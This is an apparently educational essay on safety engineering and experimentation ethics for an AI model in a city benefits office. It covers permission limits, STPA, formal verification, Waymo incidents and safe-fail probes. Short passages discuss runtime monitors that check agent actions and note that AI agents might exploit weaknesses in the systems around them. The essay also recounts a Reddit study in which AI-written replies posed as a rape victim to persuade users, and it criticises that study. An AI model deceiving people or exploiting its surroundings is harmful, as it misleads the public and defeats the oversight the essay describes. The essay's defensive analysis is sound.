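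None of these mechanisms depends on the assistant's cooperation, whereas an instruction never to stop a payment would work only as long as the assistant followed it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about machine learning in general. Training can make an unsafe output less likely but can't rule it out, so people should expect the model to fail and scrutinise the safeguards that take over when it does.

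Testing the permission limit is much easier than testing the assistant's judgement, because testers don't have to predict what the assistant might do. They can log in to its account and try the worst things they can think of, such as sending stop orders with forged approvals or while the database is restarting. They can also cut the assistant off halfway through a draft and check that everyone still gets paid.

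The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A short one for the payment limit might look like this:

- **Claim:** The assistant cannot cause a payment to stop without a caseworker's decision.
- **Argument:** Only the payment system can stop a payment. It accepts stop orders only from caseworkers' accounts, and the assistant cannot get into one.
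- **Evidence:** The access settings, the results of the attack tests and an outside engineer's review of the code.
- **Assumptions:** Caseworkers don't share passwords, the vendor can't change the access settings, and caseworkers read a draft before they approve it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that could support such a claim, including expert assessments, tabletop exercises and mathematical proofs. Each has its own test of quality. A panel of experts should have varied backgrounds and be open about its uncertainty, while a proof has to match the system people will actually use. The city has strong evidence on the access settings but none on the assumption that caseworkers read the drafts.

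### Safe parts and unsafe systems

The engineer Nancy Leveson has spent much of her career studying accidents in which no part was broken. Her first lesson, in Dobbe's summary, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on how the parts, the people and the rules interact.

Suppose the assistant correctly notices that two claimants share a bank account and flags both claims. A caseworker follows the rule that flagged claims wait for a review. The review team correctly takes the oldest files first, and it has a nine-week backlog. A couple with a joint account then gets nothing for nine weeks, although tests of the assistant, the caseworker and the review team would find no fault. Conversely, a very unreliable assistant would be quite safe if nobody used its drafts.

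Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers routinely lose sight of this difference. Scores for fairness, robustness or accuracy describe a component. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to show that a system is safe. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner to which Boeing had added a new automatic subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

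Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first agree on the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can act on the process and what information comes back. They ask how each control action could cause a hazard if it is taken when it is unsafe, not taken when it is needed, taken at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. Each answer becomes a constraint that a named person or device must enforce. The table applies this method to a caseworker's decision to suspend a payment.

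| How the action can go wrong | In the benefits office | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | A caseworker suspends a payment because of a false flag | The caseworker has to record a fact that supports the suspension, other than the flag |
| Missing action | The claimant disproves the flag, but nobody restarts the payment | Withdrawing a flag restarts the payment automatically |
| Wrong time | The payment stops before the warning letter arrives | No suspension starts until the claimant has had 14 days to reply |
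| Wrong duration | A two-week suspension continues while the file sits in a queue | A suspension ends after two weeks unless a caseworker renews it |

In all four rows, the permission limit works and the software never stops a payment, but the claimant still goes without money. An engineer who looked only at the assistant's access rights would have no reason to write any of these constraints.

Analysts using STPA also check whether whoever is meant to control a process can do so. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, ways to observe and act on the process, and a reasonably accurate model of it. Leveson found that accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match reality.

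Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. A risk classification system had helped to pick out suspects. It used illegitimate inputs, did not represent what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against one. Dobbe thinks that if officials had modelled those effects, they would have arrived at constraints that ruled out the unjustified accusations.

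That may be a little optimistic. Officials under pressure to be hard on fraud might understand what an accusation does to a family and make it anyway. An STPA workshop can identify a missing constraint, but somebody with power still has to want to impose it. Dobbe partly concedes this, warning that people can use system safety methods irresponsibly and that the methods always impose power relationships. He wants the people at risk to help design the system, so in the benefits office claimants would help draw the diagram.

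The caseworker who approves the drafts is also part of the control structure, and people are often worse at supervising a machine than its designers expect. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver who should have taken over was distracted by her phone. US investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation.

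Leveson advises changing the operator's surroundings. Operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, enough time to act in small steps, and a chance to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it. The city could hold every refusal letter for a day so that the caseworker can call it back. It could also give caseworkers few enough drafts that they can read them all.

### What a mathematical proof covers

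Testers can try a thousand ways of stopping a payment and miss the one that works. Formal verification avoids this gap by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. The property behind the payment limit is short enough to write out. For every stop order *s* in the payment system there must be an approval *a* such that

claim(*a*) = claim(*s*), time(*a*) < time(*s*), and signer(*a*) is a caseworker.

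Until recently, almost no city could have afforded such a proof. The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has only about 8,700 lines of code, but verifying it took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far cheaper method. The AI company and its partner Theorem had the language model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, shared code that programmers use to build larger programs.

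Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs and check for crashes, and rewrote the expected result of each test as a statement about all inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small trusted program, checked them, so the results don't depend on trusting Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could not have covered them all.

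This matters to the benefits office because libraries like these read the payslips and medical letters that claimants upload. An attacker can sometimes use a memory error in such a library to break into a system and steal its records. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends formal verification because it eliminates whole classes of weakness, whereas a patch repairs only one weakness. The agenda adds that AI agents might also try to exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. A proof about a document reader therefore supports the guarantee against data leaks.

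The proofs, however, apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first, and other kinds of bugs may remain. Even if a document reader never crashes and passes on a legible payslip, the assistant that receives it can still give the claimant wrong advice.

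In 2024 David Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed a much more ambitious kind of proof, which would cover an AI system's effects on the world. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

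For the benefits office, the specification might require that an eligible household's chance of losing a month's income because of the assistant stay below some small number *ε*. The world model would have to cover what caseworkers do with a draft, what claimants do with advice, and how both change their habits over time. The certificate is only as good as that model. If *δ* is the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then all the city can conclude is that

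P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is below one in a million (*ε*), and the city is 95% sure of its model of caseworkers and claimants, so *δ* is 5%. The city can then guarantee only that the risk is below about 5%. The real risk could be far lower, but the proof can't show that, and reducing *ε* would hardly lower the limit. *δ* includes everything that Clark called surprise, so it is probably large for a benefits office.

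*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of guarantee among its research areas, but acknowledges that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also describes less ambitious versions, such as building a system out of small verified parts or turning some of what an AI model has learned into ordinary verified code. It compares the model to a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but can't write down how he recognises his mother. In the benefits office, applying rates and deadlines is like programming the steering, while judging whether a claimant's letter hints at violence at home is more like recognising one's mother. The city could therefore have verified code calculate every date and amount, and limit the assistant to explaining the results.

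The specification can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to choosing what to prove, and about which model, because proofs have become easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification firm, which profits from such work, but their examples are persuasive. In one benchmark, language models wrote formal descriptions of existing software that scored nearly 100% on grammar but about 46% on agreement with the code.

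Another example is the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. When researchers asked an AI tool to translate the statement into formal language, it added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

A benefits office could make the same mistake. The city might prove that everyone with a complete file gets paid within five days, but define "complete" in a way that no real file meets. The theorem would then be true even if nobody was paid. The property about stop orders and approvals is sound, but it still holds if a caseworker approves 200 drafts in an hour without reading them. To prove something about claimants' welfare, someone would have to define welfare formally and predict how people will behave.

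*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of verification for AI agents, reports similar problems with meaning. It found no approach that combined sound proofs, complete coverage, large scale, a faithful specification and a system that remained useful. The most mature technique was runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out. It was the only one that developers had demonstrably put into production, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

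One of the studies in the survey found that blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely finished task. In a benefits office, for example, the assistant might delete a claimant's old bank details and the monitor might then block the new ones as suspicious, leaving no account for the next payment. The monitor would therefore have to treat the change of details as a single action and allow or block all of it.

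Proofs are still worth having under these conditions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a proof's boundaries give it meaning, provided that outsiders can inspect them. When a vendor offers the city a "formally verified" assistant, officials should ask which property the vendor proved, about which model, under what assumptions, and how anyone knows that the model matches the software on the city's computers.

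### When the safe state blocks the street

When in doubt, a driverless car can slow down and stop, a safe state that seems hard to improve on for one car but can block traffic when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described driverless Waymo taxis that froze mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

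Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended service in the area, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

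Waymo's account doesn't include the number of cars that got stuck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the fleet in the city at about 1,000. It emphasised a different problem, that cars lost contact with remote staff because the outage had also knocked out mobile networks. The two explanations are compatible, and it is unclear how much each contributed. Axios also pointed out that hundreds of stuck cars could block the emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire.

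Stopping is safe for one car if other traffic can get around it, but that assumption fails when the same event stops many cars. The human backup had a similar weakness, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 50. Even if the staff answer every request correctly, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and blocking the street, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

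The benefits office has the same problem with its default of referring cases to a human. In a normal month the assistant might refer 2,000 of the 40,000 cases to caseworkers, who can handle 4,000. If a software update then makes it unsure about half of all cases, it refers 20,000, and the backlog grows by 16,000 a month. Thousands of people are left without a decision, although nobody has received a wrong one. Referral to a human is a safe state only while enough caseworkers are free, so the city has to set a limit on referrals and decide what happens beyond it. For example, it could switch the assistant off and go back to the old procedure, if it still has the staff.

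Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks. A safeguard that suits a small fleet can be a hazard in a large one, but removing it also carries a risk, because the company then depends more on the software to handle unusual conditions.

In 2026 Waymo had the opposite failure, with cars that kept going where they should have stopped. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them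 an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and fixes. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo said the recent incidents involved no crashes or injuries. By its figures, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The total is also still small for judging the rarest crashes.

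The figures are consistent with the ban. The 82% is an average over all the roads and conditions the cars drove in, and Waymo had offered freeway trips to passengers in California only since November 2025. The average can be excellent while one type of place remains dangerous. The regulators were also dealing with what Leveson calls a hazard, a condition the system should never be in. A driverless car among road workers is a hazard even if nobody is hurt.

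California responded by limiting the cars' permissions. It barred them from freeways until Waymo could show that they respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but still allowed them on ordinary streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. A city can restrict its assistant in the same way, by switching off the fraud flags and letting the assistant continue to draft letters.

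### Safeguards that cause accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow warned against relying on added safeguards, the natural reaction to an incident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can follow and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices add interactions of their own, and they can encourage people to take more risks, as when ships with radar go faster in fog. One of Perrow's examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

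A benefits office could reproduce this with a second AI system that checks the drafts of the first. Suppose that caseworkers on their own miss 10% of wrong drafts and the checker misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, only 2% of wrong drafts would get past both. But caseworkers who trust the checker may read less carefully. If they come to miss 60% of the errors that reach them, the combined failure rate is

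0.2 × 0.6 = 12%,

which is worse than the 10% they missed before the city bought the checker.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where accidents seemed much rarer than his theory suggested, and called them high-reliability organisations. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knew most took over regardless of rank, and people who reported their own mistakes could expect thanks instead of punishment. On this view, safeguards work if an organisation puts enough effort into using them.

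The reply is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it may not help a benefits office much. An aircraft carrier's crew can see a crash and practises every day to avoid one, whereas a caseworker may never hear about a person who gave up after bad advice. The constant training is also expensive. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the control of American nuclear weapons, which looked like a model of high reliability, and found a long history of dangerous near misses. A good record alone therefore makes it hard to tell whether an organisation is reliable or has been lucky.

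Perrow's argument is strongest against safeguards that add something, such as another checker or alarm, and weaker against permission limits, which take an ability away. An assistant that isn't allowed to stop payments has fewer ways of interacting with the rest of the office than one that is allowed to and has three monitors watching it. Kroll and colleagues likewise prefer designs that eliminate a point of danger to designs that control it. The city should therefore first ask whether the assistant needs an ability, and add a safeguard only if it does.

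Even a limit of this kind needs attention after launch. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money, and that the drift is predictable enough to manage. A manager may give the assistant wider access for one busy week and forget to withdraw it, or increase the number of drafts each caseworker has to approve. The city can catch the forgotten access by repeating the attack tests after every update and permission change. Overloaded caseworkers are harder to spot, but a rising share of drafts approved in under a minute would be an early sign.

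## Designing a set of probes

Even after the city has guaranteed that software cannot stop a payment or refuse a claim, people can disagree about what the assistant is good for. The head of the drafting team expects drafts to give caseworkers more time for hard claims. A senior caseworker expects them to make her colleagues careless. A local debt charity thinks most delays start earlier, with forms that claimants can't complete. Each of them could be right, and more analysis is unlikely to settle the question. A set of probes lets the city try all three ideas at a scale small enough that any of them could be wrong without doing much harm.

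### Turning opinions into small experiments

Dave Snowden's 2007 blog post for The Cynefin Co, *Safe-fail probes*, sets out a procedure for this. It starts once a group has separated the parts of a problem that rules or experts can handle from the complex remainder. Evidence about the remainder conflicts, and people who have to defend a view tend to get stuck in it. So before opinions harden, the group agrees that anyone whose idea has even a remote chance of being true or useful will design a small experiment based on it. The experiment has to be consistent with the idea but needn't prove it. The senior caseworker can then propose what she would try without first winning an argument with the head of drafting.

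The group then works out the details and cost of each proposal, and other people challenge it. One method is ritual dissent, in which the presenter listens in silence while colleagues attack the plan. The challenge is meant to improve the proposals, not to pick a winner. Snowden would drop a proposal only if money or staff ran short, which he says rarely happens because the experiments are small.

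Each experiment also needs an outcome that somebody can observe. If the city doesn't record its phone calls, for example, it shouldn't probe a new way of answering them. In later guidance, Snowden uses this requirement to help choose where to probe. The group lists what it can change, keeps the changes whose effects it can monitor, and from those selects the ones it could readily amplify or dampen. Amplifying means giving a helpful pattern more cases, staff or money, and dampening means shrinking, altering or ending a harmful one.

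The probes run in parallel, even if they contradict each other. Trying the three ideas one after another would take the benefits office three times as long, and a result from the January rush might not hold in June. Staff would also be used to the first idea by the time the others were tried. But parallel probes can interfere with each other. If a claimant gets help with a form and the assistant then drafts the decision, nobody can tell which shortened the wait. Running the probes in separate districts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because caseworkers talk to each other.

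Snowden would retry an idea that failed before, because the circumstances may have changed. He also allows probes of urgent and dangerous problems, as long as the experiment itself is low-risk. The city can therefore probe the causes of wrongful refusals, provided that the probe can't itself cause one. According to Snowden's guidance, if every probe succeeds, it is a sign that the group was too cautious.

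### Monitoring or measuring

When a colleague proposed that people should know the success and failure indicators of each experiment in advance, Snowden replied that he would "change measure to monitor" and delete the part about indicators. He thinks people can't steer a complex system with targets, because the same action may not have the same effect twice. People may also notice only what they have agreed to count. If the city defines success as fewer phone calls, it could mistake a month in which confused claimants gave up for a success.

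An evaluator would worry about what happens after the probe. Suppose the city watches 20 indicators, none of which the assistant affects, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one seems to improve is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An official who chooses the measure of success after a probe has run will usually find one that the probe meets. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe how conservation programmes end up in this position. Nobody writes down alternative hypotheses or decides what will change if the results differ from expectations, and years later nobody has learned anything from the data.

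Writing down a prediction makes surprises easier to notice. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) describes field experiments in ecology as systematic monitoring "to detect surprise". The city could set one main prediction and the limits on harm in advance, and ask staff and claimants to record anything odd. If something odd looks promising, the city should test it in a new probe with new cases rather than count it as proof that the old probe worked.

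Snowden might accept most of this, since he asks in his worksheets how people might observe success or other effects, but he would probably object to a numerical threshold for expanding a probe. A threshold seems worth having in a benefits office, because the people who judge whether a pattern is good will often be the people who proposed the probe.

### One page for each probe

The city can describe each probe on one page. The hypothesis states what the probe's supporters expect and why. An exposure cap limits how many people or cases the probe may affect. A stop rule specifies the observation that ends or reverses the probe, and an amplification rule specifies the result that would justify a larger one. The page also needs a recovery plan for repairing any harm and a named owner who can end the probe without anyone's approval. Here are the three ideas in that form, with invented numbers.

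| | Draft first | Decide first | Help with forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis** | Drafts free caseworkers to spend longer on hard claims | Drafts make caseworkers careless, so the assistant should comment only after they have decided | Delays start with incomplete forms, so the assistant should help claimants and leave decisions alone |
| **Exposure cap** | 300 decisions in the north district over six weeks | 300 decisions in the east district over six weeks | 200 claimants in the west district who ask for help |
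| **Stop rule** | Caseworkers miss more than 4 of 20 planted errors, or the probe delays anyone's payment | The average wait rises by three days, or the probe delays anyone's payment | A daily check finds that the assistant wrongly discouraged someone from claiming |
| **Amplification rule** | Routine claims take a fifth less time, and caseworkers miss no more errors than unaided colleagues: add 300 decisions | The assistant finds at least 6 real errors that caseworkers missed: add 300 decisions | The share of complete forms rises from 60% to 75%: add 200 claimants |
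| **Recovery plan** | Two caseworkers stay free to redo all 300 decisions, and the city pays any shortfall within two days | Staff switch off the comments and clear the backlog with overtime, and the city makes emergency payments | Staff phone all 200 people and backdate their claims to the first conversation |
| **Owner** | The head of appeals | The payments manager | The welfare rights officer |

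Each cap is based on how many cases the office could correct by hand. It takes a separate calculation to determine whether 300 decisions are enough to reveal a problem. Staff also have to remove the planted errors before any letter goes out.

Together the probes affect at most 800 claimants. But all three use the same model, so one fault could appear in three districts at once. The city needs a rule that all three stop if the same serious fault turns up in two. None of the probes' owners should work for the vendor or depend on the project for a promotion, because either would give them a reason to delay stopping a probe.

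Suppose caseworkers in the north save eight minutes per claim but miss seven of the 20 planted errors. Caseworkers in the east save no time, but the assistant catches several mistakes. The stop rule ends the north probe. A new probe might allow drafts only for claims where a wrong decision is easy to reverse, and have caseworkers decide first on the rest. Both the head of drafting and the senior caseworker were partly right, and the city would probably not have found this out by adopting either idea everywhere.

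### People who did not volunteer

A plan for replacing late payments doesn't give the city permission to experiment on the people waiting for them. Researchers at the University of Zurich learned how much permission matters when they tested whether AI could change people's minds on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

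From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies under 1,061 posts. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that ordinary AI replies earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 3% for human replies. The rate was 18% when another model had first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and 9% for a version trained to imitate the forum's successful replies.

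Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a test run on a forum without its members' knowledge, using accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It called the risks minimal and at first defended publication, but the researchers then decided not to publish.

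The study met several standards of the one-page plan. The researchers registered it in advance, chose an outcome they could observe, and read every reply before posting it. But people didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't leave it, and no recovery plan could restore their confidence that they were arguing with humans. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts because they left out those that users later deleted. An exposure cap has to count everyone a probe reaches, here the people behind all 1,061 posts and anyone else who read the replies.

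Facebook had caused a similar dispute in 2014, when Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published a study of whether emotions spread online. For a week in 2012, the company had shown some of 689,003 users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The effects were tiny, with people who saw fewer positive posts using about one fewer positive word per thousand written. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

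The city has a duty to tell people about a test even when the risk is low. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst reasons that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of even low risks. Telling people can change how they behave, but the city can often explain the general kind of test without revealing every detail. In a letter, the office could explain that it is trying different ways of preparing decisions, that software may draft this one, and that a caseworker will make the final decision. A box on the form would let the claimant choose the ordinary procedure. Choosing it must not mean a longer wait, or people who need the money for rent won't feel free to refuse.

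### Who bears the failures, and who can leave

Individual consent can't settle every ethical question about a probe. Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a new technology is already a social experiment, because nobody can foresee all its effects. Often nobody can identify everyone it will affect, and nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person veto a large benefit to everyone else.

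He therefore started from four principles of medical ethics, studied how three codes for research on humans apply them, and adapted the results to technology. This gave him 16 conditions, which the table groups by principle.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | Try the assistant on closed files first, and keep enough caseworkers who can work without it |
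| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Name an owner, and say how claimants would gain |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Hold a public council vote, ask claimants to review the stop rules, and offer the ordinary procedure |
| Be just | Leave out vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Guarantee payments during the probe, and don't always use the poorest district |

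Collective approval replaces the individual veto, and the other conditions protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice. These conditions leave much to judgement, since people will disagree about which risks the city can "reasonably" contain. They can also conflict with the purpose of the probe. Nearly everyone who deals with a benefits office is vulnerable in some way, and if the city left out people with poor literacy or no fixed address, it would learn least about the people a bad letter hurts most. Van de Poel's alternatives, extra protection or a particular benefit, are more useful here. For example, a caseworker could phone each of these claimants before any decision took effect.

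The three probes also burden people differently. When the assistant drafts first, the office saves time while claimants bear the errors. When caseworkers decide first, people in the same queue may wait longer, and they can't leave the probe because they never joined it. The form helper is the easiest to leave because claimants have to ask for it. But those who ask may be unusually comfortable with software, so the results may not apply to other claimants.

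Caseworkers are experimental subjects too. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI in workplaces, where leaving an experiment could mean leaving a job. The city could promise not to use data from a probe to discipline anyone. It could also limit each claimant to one probe a year, since small risks can add up for someone who lives in a district that is convenient for testing.

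### Why people object to experiments

Residents may object even if the city does all this. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies covering nine areas of life, with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment comparing the two. In one scenario, a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections could use posters, use badges, or assign the two at random to see which worked better.

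Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubted that people dislike experiments themselves. Suppose 10% of residents dislike AI drafts and a different 10% dislike AI help with forms. Each policy alone upsets 10% of residents, but an experiment with both upsets 20%, even if nobody objects to experimenting. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared the rating of the experiment with each person's rating of the policy they liked less.

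Participants in the original studies had each rated only one option, so the reanalysis had to approximate this by pairing answers from different people. Across the seven reanalysed scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The paper argues that the hospital scenario had a different flaw, because the director in the experiment withholds a reminder that might save lives and participants are given no reason for it.

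Heck, Chabris and colleagues, quoted in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), then ran five preregistered studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. People often disapproved of the experiment even when they approved of both policies. So some aversion to experiments seems real, although the 2019 studies probably also measured dislike of one of the policies.

The dispute suggests a check that officials can make before starting a probe, which is to ask whether they would defend each version if everyone in the district received it. The Zurich study fails this check, because hardly anyone would defend a policy of software posing as rape victims. If every version passes, the city can fairly tell residents who object to being experimented on that giving the assistant to all 40,000 cases at once would also expose people to unknown effects without asking them, and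 would leave nobody to compare them with. Van de Poel cites a European expert group that worried about citizens being enrolled in this way in "experiments which are not called by name".

### What happened when ecologists tried it

Ecologists have been trying to manage by experiment since the 1970s, an approach they call adaptive management. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) describes it as the process that allows safe-to-fail experiments on large systems that people have to manage anyway. Managers agree on goals with the people affected, choose several possible actions, and decide how to interpret the results. They then act, monitor what happens, and adjust.

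They have rarely done all of this. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most included no experiment, and the few experiments that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. The verdict carries some weight because Walters helped develop the method.

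*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 scientific articles on adaptive management. Only 61, under 5%, claimed to put it into practice, and these covered 54 projects. Half of the projects had published numerical results, but only 13 also compared their results with an explicit model of how the system worked. Three of those 13 had tried only one management action.

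Many of the articles never set out to report a project, so the 5% isn't a failure rate. Westgate and colleagues warn that they may have missed good work in technical reports or under other names. And 58 articles described projects still being set up, almost as many as described projects under way or complete, which could mean a recent surge or a lot of plans that were never carried out. The reviews give good evidence that agencies seldom carry out adaptive management, but much less evidence about how well it works when they do.

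Walters blamed institutions for most of the failures. Agencies lacked money for the extra monitoring, decision makers didn't want to admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of organising the programme. *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, a later review of 65 wildlife papers by Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, broadly supports this view. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% came from the management process, such as vague goals and staff turnover, 14% from laws and institutions, and 13% from the ecosystem. The benefits office would avoid the ecosystem obstacles but could easily have most of the others.

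Two of Holling's cases show the difference leadership can make. In the Florida Everglades, scientists and officials came to understand the wetland well, but four levels of government were involved, and no leader survived the politics between them. The experiments were lost, and the region became locked into a very expensive restoration. In Kristianstad, a small Swedish city surrounded by wetlands, people rejected the usual dikes and drainage after a flood crisis. A senior leader guided years of experiments and public education, sometimes holding a solution back until the public understood it. These are Holling's own recollections, and the cases differ in many other ways, so they illustrate Walters's point about leadership more than they prove it.

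Public support isn't enough without monitoring. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, cites California's marine reserves. The law required an adaptive approach, and many people helped choose the sites, but there was little commitment to finding out which sites were doing any good.

Johnson and Pine think the incentives of public agencies make such failures predictable. An official who makes a public prediction risks being seen to be wrong, while one who follows procedure is usually safe. Johnson and Pine suggest rewarding managers who change course in response to evidence. They also recommend a written record of each decision, so that the reasons aren't lost when staff leave.

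The best-documented success is the management of duck hunting in the United States. Since 1995 managers have used several competing models of the bird population to set each year's hunting rules, and have then given more weight to the models that predicted best. Suppose they trust two models equally, and one had given the year's bird count a probability of 30% and the other 10%. By Bayes' rule, their trust in the first becomes

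(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%,

and next year's rules start from there. According to Johnson and Pine, the managers also came to see that their original goal, the largest sustainable harvest, was a poor substitute for what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying it. This supports Snowden's worry about fixed measures, but the managers were in a good position to reconsider because they had written their goal down and kept records for years.

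Claimants are in some ways a harder subject than ducks, because they can read the rules and look for loopholes. Johnson and Pine advise against adaptive management where uncertainty is so deep that people don't know what they don't know, which is the situation Snowden designed his probes for. They would also reserve it for decisions that recur and that managers can still change. The legal scholar Holly Doremus, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, wants managers to formally analyze what they could learn, and what it would be worth, before they choose an adaptive approach. The city would gain little from a probe of the form helper if officials had already signed a contract for AI drafts that left no money for anything else.

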